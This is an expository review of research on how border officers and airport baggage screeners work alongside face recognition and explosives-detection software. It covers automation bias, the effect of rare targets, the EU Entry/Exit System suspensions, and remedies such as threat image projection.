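Even with enough colleagues, short shifts and a working radio, an officer has to compare a stranger's face with a photograph. People make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces, though the task seems simple because they recognise their friends so easily. Carragher and Hancock put typical error rates at 10–20% when the pictures are good, and above 30% when the pictures vary as much as they do in practice.

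Professionals are not necessarily better than other people at matching faces. In 2014 David White and colleagues tested officers who issue Australian passports. When the officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On other tests they were no more accurate than students or the general public. Individual officers differed greatly, but those with more experience did not do better. Although these officers do not guard a border, the result suggests that years of experience are not enough to make someone good at matching faces.

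Mismatches are harder to spot when they are rare. In another 2014 study, Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger showed people pairs of photographs taken about a year and a half apart on average. People missed a larger share of the mismatched pairs when these made up 10% of the total than when they made up half. The effect persisted when people could correct their answers or look at the pair again, so hasty key presses cannot explain all of it.

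For border security, errors at the referrals desk may matter more than errors at the monitoring screens. Suppose 100 impostors try the gates, the gates accept 0.1% of them, as Frontex's target allows, and referrals officers wrongly accept 14% of the impostors they see. On average, the gates would admit 0.1 impostors and send 99.9 to the desk, where officers would admit about 14. Nearly every impostor who entered the country would do so because an officer overruled the gate's correct rejection. Even a perfect monitoring officer could prevent almost none of these entries. If the gates accepted 10% of impostors, because real impostors choose passports of people they resemble, 10 would get past the gates and about 13 past the desk, so errors at both posts would matter.

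The 14% may overstate the risk at a real desk, where officers know that the gate has refused the traveller, can ask questions and can examine the passport for tampering. Most desks at British border controls also have a facial recognition camera, called Imposter Detection Equipment, which helps officers judge whether the traveller is the passport's rightful holder. Under Border Force's procedures, referrals officers should consider using it, but Neal's inspectors did not see anyone use it at any of the three airports. They suggested that officers may have had little reason to, because so many referrals came from faulty records rather than mismatched faces.

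### What changes when the computer answers first

A monitoring officer who looks at an accepted traveller already knows that the gate found a match. Fysh and Bindemann tested whether such a result influences people. They showed students 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", as if a computer had already compared the faces. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. They told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels, and another 30 to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

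| Pair and label | Students told to ignore labels | Students told to check pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, right label | 81% correct | 85% correct |
| Same person, wrong label | 72% | 66% |
| Different people, right label | 69% | 70% |
| Different people, wrong label | 61% | 48% |

The labels influenced students even when they tried to ignore them. Students who were checking the labels did worst on the pairs that matter most for security, where the label said "same" but the faces belonged to different people. They spotted fewer than half of these, compared with 69% of the pairs showing different people when the label said "unresolved". Correct labels did not help these students detect impostors, as they spotted almost the same share when the label said "different" as when it said "unresolved".

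Real gates are wrong far less often than these labels, so officers have better reason to trust them. A third experiment tried to build up trust in the labels. Another 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and were told after each of the first 70 whether their answer was right. Wrong labels then appeared in the last 70 pairs. Among those pairs, students were 25 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones when the faces showed the same person, and 39 points less accurate when they showed different people.

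This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing a first failure, but the 39-point drop is uncertain. It is based on only 30 answers, because each student saw one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the last part. These students were also worse than the other groups at spotting different people, whatever the label. Early feedback may have contributed, because it nearly always confirmed that two faces belonged to the same person, and such feedback strengthens the prevalence effect.

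Fysh and Bindemann did not measure how well their students performed without labels, so they could not tell whether people and computers did better together than either did alone. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five experiments with members of the public. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces alone, half showing different people, and then judged another 84 with a simulated face recognition system to help them. They knew they should correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

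| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict | 97.6% correct | 75.5% correct | 83.5% correct |
| Gave a verdict and a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate, and participants knew its accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Less accurate, and participants did not know its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
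| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

People were more accurate with each system in the table than without it, but less accurate than the system alone. In the first row, the system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people who used it made about 14 on average. They must have rejected about a dozen correct verdicts each, even though they knew how accurate the system was. They also often failed to correct its mistakes. When the system wrongly labelled two different people "same", people were about 15 percentage points less accurate than when they worked alone.

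Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform the system when it was wrong only on easy pairs. At least 89% of people had judged each of those pairs correctly without help, so people should have been able to overrule the obvious mistakes and accept everything else. They still did worse than the system, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system got them wrong. This weakens one of the main reasons for having an officer at the gates, which is to catch mistakes that any human would notice. Fysh and Bindemann cite reports of such mistakes, in which British gates accepted men travelling on women's passports.

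Participants did not follow the computer blindly, though. Using a system that was right only 55% of the time did not change their accuracy, whether or not they knew how inaccurate it was.

These experiments count every error equally, which a border agency would not do. Participants leaned towards answering "different", so more of their mistakes would have delayed an honest traveller than admitted an impostor. An agency might accept some extra delay to catch a few more impostors. The participants were also members of the public who were paid £2.50 and had nothing at stake. But given how White's passport officers performed, it would be unwise to assume that border officers would do much better.

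A 2024 study by Melina Mueller and colleagues made the task more realistic by using the actual decisions of a highly accurate face recognition system, faces reflecting the ethnic mix of London, and a set of pairs in which only 10% showed different people. The system was right on every pair, so always agreeing with it would have given a perfect score, but no participant got one. Participants were about equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its verdict. When they saw only the verdict, however, they leaned more towards answering "same" and were too confident about difficult pairs.

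The study shows that people keep overruling correct verdicts even when a system makes no mistakes. Because the system was perfect, people could only make its results worse, so the study cannot show whether human checks are useful when a system does make mistakes.

### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Officers at passport offices do a different face-matching task. When someone applies for a passport, software can search a database of existing holders for similar faces, which should expose a person applying under a second name. An officer then decides whether any of those faces is the applicant's.

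White and colleagues tested people on this task in 2015, using software that returned a list of the eight most similar faces from a database of passport photographs. People made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and over 60% of those for children. According to Carragher and Hancock, participants picked out the right face in only 45% of the lists that contained it, and correctly rejected only 45% of those that did not. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students.

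This task is harder than the one at a gate because the software has selected lookalikes. A better search algorithm can make it harder still, since the wrong faces on the list will look more like the applicant. Experienced, specially trained facial examiners outscored both the students and the passport officers by about 20 percentage points. Some combination of selection, training and mentoring apparently helped them, though ordinary practice didn't seem to help.

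### When people and machines make the same mistakes

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Let g be the share of impostors that a gate accepts, and let h be the share of those accepted impostors whom an officer would also accept. The share who get past both is

g × h.

The officer's ordinary error rate is not a safe estimate of h, because impostors who fool the gate probably resemble the passport photograph unusually well and so may fool the officer too.

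Suppose that a gate accepts 0.1% of impostors, or 100 in 100,000, and that an officer carefully examines everyone it accepts. If the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the gate's, and the officer has the 14% error rate from White's test, 14 in 100,000 impostors will get past both. If the officer accepts half of the impostors who fooled the gate, 50 will get past both. If the officer accepts all of them, 100 will, as many as with no officer. Separate tests of the officer and the gate would give the same results in all three cases, so only a test of both together can show how much the officer adds.

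Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy on pairs of face photographs with a real face recognition algorithm's similarity scores, to see whether both find the same pairs difficult. When the photographs showed the same person, the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to do worse on pairs with lower similarity scores. When they showed different people, the correlation was only −0.27. People did somewhat worse on pairs with higher scores, but there were many exceptions. This is fairly encouraging, because impostors are pairs of different people, and a weak correlation means that officers could catch some of the impostors the gate accepts. However, the algorithm made no mistakes on these photographs, so the correlations are based on its scores rather than on actual errors.

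An officer who sees that the gate has accepted someone becomes more likely to accept that person too. This can make the officer's mistakes more like the gate's, even if the officer would have judged the faces differently alone, and so it raises h. Hiding the gate's decision until the officer has answered would avoid this. Carragher and Hancock cite studies in which a weighted average of a person's independent answer and an algorithm's was more accurate than either alone. At a border, though, an officer would have to examine every traveller, and the gates exist largely to save that labour.

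### Morphed photographs

An impostor can exploit this weakness with a morph, a photograph blended from two faces. Because it resembles both people, it can deceive both the gate and an officer, so their errors are likely to coincide.

In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (2017), David Robertson and colleagues tested whether people would accept a morph, a picture that blends two faces, as a match. People who did not know that a picture might be a morph accepted equal blends 68% of the time. Another group, who had been briefly told about this kind of fraud, accepted 21%. However, these morphs were crude. When Robin Kramer and colleagues used better ones in 2019, people made many errors in detecting them, and training did not help. A simple computer model did better than the people.

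Sankini Godage and colleagues ran similar tests with several hundred people from more than 40 countries, mostly government employees such as border guards, passport officials and document examiners. Some judged whether a single picture was a morph, and others compared a suspect picture with a trustworthy one of the same person. Many of these professionals failed to detect the morphs, and on average the participants were less accurate than the automatic detectors the researchers tested.

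People in these tests had been told that some of the pictures were fakes, and morphs were much more common than at any border. An officer who hasn't seen a morph for years would probably do worse. The passport office is a better place to stop morphs, because staff there can take the applicant's photograph instead of accepting one that somebody may have altered.

### Europe's Entry/Exit System

Officers must also be ready to take over when the machines fail or cannot keep up. The European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES) has regularly required them to do so at some borders. It records the fingerprints and faces of short-term visitors from outside the EU and replaces passport stamps with electronic records. It started in stages in October 2025 and became mandatory at every external border crossing of the 29 participating countries on 10 April 2026.

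Registering a new visitor in the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) takes longer than stamping a passport, so the rules let countries suspend part of the system for 90 days after the rollout was completed in April, with a possible 60 more to cover the summer (Biometric Update, *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April*). Countries could stop collecting fingerprints and facial images for up to six hours at a time (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*).

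Border authorities soon used this option. The day after the full launch, Lisbon, Porto and Faro airports halted the system in the morning and restarted it in the afternoon, according to Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports*. Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that by August, authorities were saying they had to switch the system off when travellers overwhelmed it. British officials had also relaxed some border checks in 2011, a case that a later section examines.

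Queues grow quickly when passengers arrive faster than border control can process them, as happens at Brussels Airport. Belgian officials said the airport could process 500 to 600 passengers an hour from outside the Schengen area, Europe's zone without internal border checks. On busy days, nearly 3,500 arrived between 6 and 10 a.m. (UA.News, *Commissioner Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas*). If they arrived at a steady rate, 1,100 to 1,500 would still be waiting at 10 a.m., and the last to arrive would wait about two to three hours. Some passengers waited up to five hours.

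When a border post stops collecting biometric data, guards still have to open a digital file on each visitor and log the passport. But they can no longer rely on the system to compare the visitor's face and fingerprints with an earlier record, so they have to judge by eye whether the passport belongs to the person holding it. Passport officers in White's study accepted one false photograph in seven on this task. Guards also have to do it when the hall is full, and Fysh and Bindemann note that people match faces less accurately under time pressure. The visitor also leaves no biometric record, which could make it harder to recognise the same person under another name later.

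The delays have not affected every border equally. Biometric Update's *EU decides not to suspend the EES even as it admits difficulties* reports that officials refused to suspend the whole system and said only about 20 of the EU's 1,500 crossing points were under serious pressure. In a survey by the British travel association Abta, half the travellers who had used the EES reported waiting less than 30 minutes. But a few crowded airports can handle a large share of all visitors, and an impostor can choose which airport to use.

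The EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, defends the system as a security measure. According to UA.News, he said that it had recorded nearly 230 million entries and exits, and that border authorities had refused entry to about 80,000 people, including 2,000 they considered a security threat. That is roughly one suspected threat in every 115,000 crossings. The figures don't distinguish people whom guards identified from fingerprints or faces from those they would have stopped anyway because of an invalid document or a watchlist entry, so they don't show how much security a border post loses when it switches off biometric collection for an afternoon.

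The permission to suspend biometric collection expired on 6 September 2026. Later that month, Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* reported that at least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had informal approval to continue the suspension without a new deadline. The reasons included heavy traffic, software faults that had stopped biometric data from reaching the system correctly, and guards in some countries being unable to open travellers' files.

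In October, associations representing Europe's airports and airlines asked for a permanent right to suspend biometric registration when waits become excessive. They complained that queues routinely exceeded two hours, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*. They also asked for more automated border controls and better ways for travellers to register in advance, which could reduce the need for suspensions. Without enough of these improvements, suspensions would leave guards to match faces by eye at the busiest times, when they have the least time to check each traveller.

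## How do airport screeners perform when a machine checks the bag first?

Airport screeners traditionally inspect an X-ray image of every cabin bag. Many airports have added software that checks the image for explosives and puts a red frame around anything suspicious. The software is most useful for bare explosives, which lack the battery, wires and detonator of a complete bomb. These explosives often look like a harmless organic mass, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre.

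*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that machines of a common European standard mark 75–90% of explosives, but also 6–20% of harmless bags. CASRA reports that in most countries a marked bag automatically goes to a second screener, who swabs it for traces of explosives or opens it. Other countries let the first screener study the marked area and clear the alarm on screen, because searching a fifth of all bags would hold up the queue.

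Airports also have to choose which images the screener sees. The screener can look at every image, or only at those that raised an alarm, which is called alarm-only viewing. Let m be the share of bombs that the software marks, a the share of marked bombs that the screener sends for search, and u the share of unmarked bombs that the screener finds anyway. If a search always finds the bomb, a screener who sees every image and may clear alarms finds

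m × a + (1 − m) × u

of all bombs. Alarm-only viewing removes the second part of the sum, because nobody looks at the bags that the software passed. When the software misses a bomb, the bomb gets through. A screener who sees every image still has a chance to find it, but how good a chance depends on u. Automatic search of marked bags makes a equal to 1.

Software that detects only explosives also leaves screeners to find guns and knives without help. If screeners saw only the bags that set off an alarm, a gun would get through unless a second detector marked it or something else in the bag set off an alarm.

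### How often screeners act on alarms

Most of the evidence on a and u comes from one Swiss group's experiments with professional screeners, so it depends heavily on that group's images and methods. In Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger's *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), 122 screeners searched simulated bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, each using one of three versions of the software. CASRA reports the results.

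| Software | Explosives marked | Harmless bags marked | Alarms that were true | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to raise fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The first two versions have almost the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 1.9, and differ only in their decision criterion. Yet screeners acted on 48% of alarms from the stricter version and only 28% from the other. With all three versions, the share of alarms that screeners acted on was close to the share that were true.

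Screeners acted on true alarms more often than false ones. But with the software that marked a fifth of harmless bags, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have met many false alarms start to dismiss the true ones. The benefit for the airport was that screeners also cleared enough false alarms to keep the share of harmless bags sent for search about the same with all three versions.

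A much smaller share of alarms is true at a real checkpoint than in the experiment. CASRA estimates that 1–2% of the images a screener sees at a checkpoint contain simulated explosives, nearly all of them from test images or covert tests. If the rate were 1%, about 4% of the first version's alarms would be true, and about 11% of the second's. Screeners who adjusted to these odds as they did in the experiment would dismiss nearly every alarm.

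CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of alarms are true, airports should tell screeners to send every marked bag for search. If 1% of images contain explosives and the software marks 86% of those, at least half of its alarms will be true only if it marks fewer than 0.9% of harmless bags. Even the better machines that CASRA describes mark several times as many, so under this rule screeners would never clear an alarm themselves. CASRA considers this feasible if the software marks about 5% of bags, which airports could search without extra staff.

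### Bombs the machine does not mark

The 2022 experiment tested what happens when passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags, which shortens queues but clutters the image. It analysed data from 98 professional screeners, who each judged 384 images. Sixteen images contained a bomb built into an electronic device, and the software marked 12 of these along with 34 harmless images. One group had the software and saw the devices in separate trays, another had the software and saw them inside bags, and a third saw them in trays without the software.

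| Screeners' response | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the alarm on a marked bomb | 42% | 54% |
| Missed an unmarked bomb | 60% | 82% |
| Dismissed a false alarm | 87% | 92% |

Software helped screeners find more bombs when devices were in trays, but in both groups that used it, screeners found fewer bombs than the software had marked. Huegli and colleagues suggest that true alarms are harder to recognise in a cluttered bag. The averages also fit a simpler explanation, that clutter may mostly have made screeners more reluctant to call for a search. On marked images, d′, a measure of how well screeners told true alarms from false ones, was about 1.3 in both groups. These figures are rough, because the two groups' rates of dismissing false alarms did not differ significantly.

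The paper attributes the missed unmarked bombs to screeners relying too much on the software. This is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, and these may have been very hard to see. The paper does not report how often screeners without software found the same four.

The results for devices inside bags show how much the arrangement could matter. The table below assumes that a search always finds a bomb and that screeners judge each image the same way under every arrangement.

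| Arrangement | Bombs found, out of 100 | Harmless bags searched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Screener sees every image and may clear alarms | 39 | 35 |
| Screener sees only marked images and may clear alarms | 35 | 7 |
| Staff search every marked bag, and nobody views the rest | 75 | 90 |
| Staff search every marked bag, and a screener views the rest | 80 | 117 |

Letting screeners clear alarms causes far more of these bombs to be missed than not having them view unmarked bags. Requiring a search after every alarm roughly doubles the number of bombs found, while having screeners also view the unmarked images adds only four or five. Huegli and colleagues recommend the last arrangement, which finds the most bombs but requires over three times as many searches as the first.

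In a later experiment, screeners did much better at finding bombs that the software missed. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 99 professional screeners, whose software again marked 75% of bombs. These bombs were not inside electronic devices, so their wires and other parts were easier to recognise. Screeners found 90–93% of them. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must also have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. For bombs like these, screeners who see every image find more than the software alone, and they would miss at least 15 more in every 100 if they saw only the images it marked.

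The 2025 figures may somewhat overstate screeners' performance, because bombs appeared in 12% of images, against about 4% in the 2022 experiment, and the analysis left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates. But differences in the bombs probably explain much of the difference between the 2022 and 2025 results. An airport that dropped the human check because of the 2022 result would lose a useful safeguard against ordinary bombs.

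The 2025 experiment also examined misplaced alarms, where the software frames something harmless while a gun or knife lies elsewhere in the bag. One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another only on bags with a gun or knife, and a third on both. Screeners in the two groups with misplaced alarms missed more knives, by about eight percentage points. Detection of guns, which are easier to recognise, fell less. A screener may look at the frame, decide correctly that it contains no explosive, and stop searching. If every alarm automatically led to staff opening the bag, they would have another chance to find the knife.

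### Yes-or-no alarms and graded ones

If people ignore alarms because so many are false, it might help to tell them how certain each alarm is. Zhou (2026) tested this in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* with graduate students who screened bags for a simulated subway. A yes-or-no alarm displayed either "Danger" or "Safe", while a graded alarm could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe" when the system was less certain. The system was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the group, and 30% of bags contained a forbidden item.

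With the yes-or-no alarm, students did better as the system became more reliable, and at each level they did better than the system alone. With the graded alarm, they did worst when the system was most reliable. At 90% reliability, their d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone and about 2.8 for students with the yes-or-no alarm. At 70% and 80%, the two kinds of alarm did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that grading helps with a less reliable system either.

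Zhou suggests that the extra messages lose their value when the system is nearly always right, and mainly cause confusion. The experiment's own settings show that they still carried useful information. These are the expected numbers in 100 images at 90% reliability:

| Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 |
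| Safe | 1 | 56 |

The system makes ten errors in these 100 images, six of them among the 16 with an uncertain message. Students could have accepted the confident messages and concentrated on those 16. If the result is real, they had the information they needed but did not use it well, perhaps because the uncertain images were also the hardest to judge.

The result needs confirming before anyone designs a checkpoint around it. The analysis included only 18 students, six at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the system, although the experiment was partly meant to test whether people do better or worse than the system alone.

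The students in Zhou's study also tried a form of alarm-only viewing, in which the system hid the images it judged safe. Those using the 70% system had little faith in this mode, knowing that it would hide 30% of the forbidden items. Those using the 90% system rated it above the other two kinds of alarm. The paper left this mode out of its analysis of detection because students judged a different set of images, so the ratings measure how much they liked it, not how well it worked.

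### Screening for longer than 20 minutes

European rules require screeners to stop inspecting images after 20 minutes and take a break or do another job. The limit seems to come from vigilance research like Mackworth's rather than from studies of baggage screening. In a simulated test by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), one group of screeners worked for 60 minutes with breaks and another without, and neither group's performance fell.

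Many airports insert fictional threats into images of passengers' bags and record whether screeners find them, so performance can be measured during real work. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study that used these records at an international airport. In the study, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others worked for about 20 minutes. The screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint and inspected 436,512 images in all.

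The two groups found almost the same share of inserted threats, 85.5% with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. Within the long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute, and only about 15% of the images came from such busy periods. Buser and colleagues report that a 2016 study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found a similar pattern in another airport's records. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it stayed steady.

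The long sessions give a somewhat favourable picture of performance, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. They worked 35 minutes on average, so the results for the last part of the hour come from people who chose to carry on. In a survey afterwards, they said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average. Buser and colleagues therefore suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes instead of 60.

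A much larger set of records shows a small decline in detection even within the 20-minute limit. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 inserted threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years. Detection fell faster when the pace was high. If images arrive evenly, the paper's statistical model implies a loss of about one percentage point over 20 minutes, far less than the decline in Mackworth's experiment.

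The laboratory decrement therefore appears in real screening too, but it is much weaker and occurs mainly when screeners are busy. Like some of the laboratory results, this is evidence against dullness as the cause. The findings also don't fit well with the idea that people have a limited supply of attention. In the four-month study, screeners got faster and sent fewer bags for search as a session went on, whereas tired people might be expected to slow down. Buser and colleagues favour Joshua Rubinstein's theory that people save effort by searching more quickly and therefore report fewer targets.

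In both field studies, differences between individual screeners mattered far more than time on task. In the four-month study, these differences explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined. Choosing and training screeners well would probably improve detection more than enforcing shorter sessions.

These records measure only how well screeners find inserted images, which are much more common than real bombs and come with immediate feedback. Screeners' attention to real bombs, which almost never appear, could decline faster without anyone noticing.

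### What covert tests show

In a covert test, a tester tries to take a fake weapon or explosive through a working checkpoint without the staff knowing that a test is under way. Unlike inserted images, this also checks what happens after a screener reports a threat, and whether someone could carry a weapon or explosive through under their clothes.

In June 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got through airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts. If these had been a random sample of possible attempts, the true detection rate would probably lie between 1% and 12%. In 2017, ABC News reported on another round of tests, citing a source familiar with the results who said that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". This is much weaker evidence than a count, and the second round may have used different objects, hiding places or airports, so it doesn't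 establish that screening had improved.

The American results are much worse than those of the European field study, in which screeners found about 86% of inserted threats, but the two sets of results measure different things. Covert testers know the procedures and can choose a method they expect to work. Some also carry the object on their bodies, where no baggage screener could see it. In one of the 2015 tests, a metal detector correctly sounded an alarm, but the officer who then patted the tester down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

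The government keeps most results of covert tests secret because a list of successful methods would help attackers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published only a short summary of the 2017 tests, which identified weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures without saying how much each contributed. From 2015, inspectors at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a formal process for fixing them. The process had resolved none of them by September 2018, according to a 2019 audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

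Even an outsider who knew the full failure rate could not tell what to fix. Suppose covert testers get bombs through in 80% of attempts at each of two airports. At the first, the software marks only 20% of the bombs, but screeners send every marked bag to be searched and the searches find the bombs. At the second, the software marks 80%, but screeners mistakenly clear three-quarters of the alarms. The first airport needs better software, while the second should stop letting screeners clear alarms. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to record whether the machine raised an alarm, what the screener did next and whether the search found the bomb.

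A failure rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A checkpoint could pass nearly every test by searching everybody thoroughly, but the queues would be intolerably long. Because testers choose their methods, their success rate does not show how likely a real attacker is to succeed.

### Alarm-only viewing and remote screening in 2026

Alarm-only viewing is already routine for checked baggage in the United States. Explosives detectors clear most suitcases, and officers in a separate room see only the images that raised an alarm. This arrangement suits checked baggage because passengers may pack many things in it, such as knives, that are banned from the cabin.

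The case for showing screeners only the images that trigger an alarm is getting stronger as cabin baggage scanners improve. Huegli and colleagues report that scanners using computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, can flag at least 80% of explosives and no more than 5% of harmless bags. Suppose that 1% of bags contain an explosive, including those planted as tests. If a machine just met these figures, a screener would see about 58 images for every 1,000 bags, and one in seven would show a bag with an explosive. The screener could study each image for longer, and the prevalence effect would be weaker. But one in five explosives would pass without anyone looking at the image.

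Cabin screening would also need software that reliably detects guns, knives and other forbidden objects. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues described such software as a way to improve screening further, and still recommended that screeners inspect every image. No airport appears to have published detection rates for cabin bags when screeners view only the images that trigger an alarm, so outsiders cannot check whether this works as well as the existing arrangement.

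Better evidence supports remote screening of cabin bags. The airport sends images from several X-ray machines to screeners in a quiet room, who can take whichever bag comes next instead of waiting for one machine. Airports have screened checked baggage this way for many years, and some European airports now do the same with cabin bags. At the airport that Latscha and colleagues studied, the same screeners worked both in the remote room and at the checkpoint. They missed about 13% of inserted threats at the checkpoint, and their miss rate was 1.14 percentage points lower in the remote room.

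The remote room had less noise and no impatient passengers, but the study could not separate the effects of these differences from those of others, such as lighting. It also lacked data on false alarms, so it could not rule out that screeners who cannot see the queue are more willing to send a bag for search, rather than better at recognising threats. Detection fell during a session at the same rate in both places, so screeners in a quiet room still need breaks.

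## What helps people catch rare failures?

Employers use rest breaks, quiet rooms and time limits, such as the 30 minutes recommended at passport gates, to reduce fatigue and distraction. Other remedies include making targets seem less rare, teaching operators that the system can fail, having them form their own opinion before they see the system's answer, and assigning better or more people. The evidence for most of these remedies comes from volunteers or from professionals judging test images.

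| Remedy | Who took part in the main tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional threats in X-ray images | Screeners at work | Repeat inspections and upkeep of the images |
| Bursts of frequent targets | Volunteers, and professionals judging test images | Time spent on test cases, and more false alarms |
| Deliberate failures in training | Volunteers | Training time |
| Manual control at intervals | Volunteers | Time without the automation |
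| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Volunteers | A person must examine every case |
| Graded confidence | Volunteers | Little time, but sometimes worse decisions |
| Selecting people by ability | Screeners at work (job records), volunteers (short tests) | Testing time and fewer eligible candidates |
| A second reviewer | Volunteers | Up to twice the staff |

### Fictional threats in real bags

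Airports use a system called threat image projection (TIP) to insert fictional threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to 1–4% of bag images. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

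Airports use threat image projection (TIP) mainly to measure screeners' performance, but it also makes threats seem more common. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of images contained a fictional threat, which would still count as low prevalence in laboratory studies. But in the phone game *Airport Scanner*, detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which suggests that raising the share of images with threats from almost zero to a few per cent could improve detection considerably.

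There is little published evidence that threat image projection (TIP) improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. Governments keep most performance data secret, so outsiders cannot check how large the improvement was or whether the airports differed in other ways.

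There is better evidence that TIP scores predict how well screeners find real objects. Buser and colleagues compared four years of TIP records, covering 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which real objects were hidden in bags. Screeners found 79% of these objects. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the object, which would raise the detection rate from 79% to about 85%. The comparison doesn't show that practice with fictional threats made screeners better at finding real ones.

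The system can also mislead screeners into assuming a bag is safe once it reports that the image contains no fictional threat, even though a suspicious shape could then be a real bomb. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests, which remind screeners that threats can be real. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of the fictional images unrealistic. Average scores rose over the four years, but it was unclear how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the pictures, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced every year. The system adds a modest amount of work for screeners, at most 29 repeat inspections per 1,000 bags.

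### Bursts of targets and scattered test cases

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which held a target, and got no feedback. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags interrupted the search. Half of the extra bags held a target, and people got feedback on them. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to say "target".

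Professionals may benefit more from the bursts. In later studies, bursts also improved sensitivity among cytologists, who examine cell samples for signs of cancer, and among the newly trained airport officers described earlier, although practice could explain some of the officers' improvement.

The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases. A screener who inspects five images a minute would get through 40 in eight minutes. CREST, a British centre for security research, notes that people's expectation of how often a target appears builds up slowly with experience, so a burst may have to overcome an expectation formed over years of harmless bags. Repeating bursts as often as the 2007 experiment did would mean 400 test bags for every 1,000 real ones.

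Becker and colleagues found that scattering single test cases through the work was as effective as presenting them in one long burst. In the last of their four experiments, 81 students searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of searches. Adding 50 test cases, all containing a target, to 150 ordinary searches raised detection in the ordinary searches from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. Those 150 searches contained only 30 targets, so the 50 extra searches helped students find fewer than two more of them. The extra work is worthwhile only if a miss has very serious consequences.

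A more serious limitation is that the benefit depended on which letter the test cases showed. Four-fifths of them showed the same letter, and detection of that letter rose from 71% to 79%. Detection of the other letter rose from 67% to 70%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, students who saw only one of the letters in the test cases got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that students had learned to look first at items resembling the letter they kept seeing.

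Showing screeners fictional threats that are mostly pistols might therefore do little to help them detect an unusual kind of bomb. Practice with known faults might also not help a control-room operator notice a new one. The letter experiment was a severe test, because Becker and colleagues chose two letters with no features in common. In the 2007 baggage experiment, detection improved even though the guns and knives in the bursts were different from the ones people had to find afterwards.

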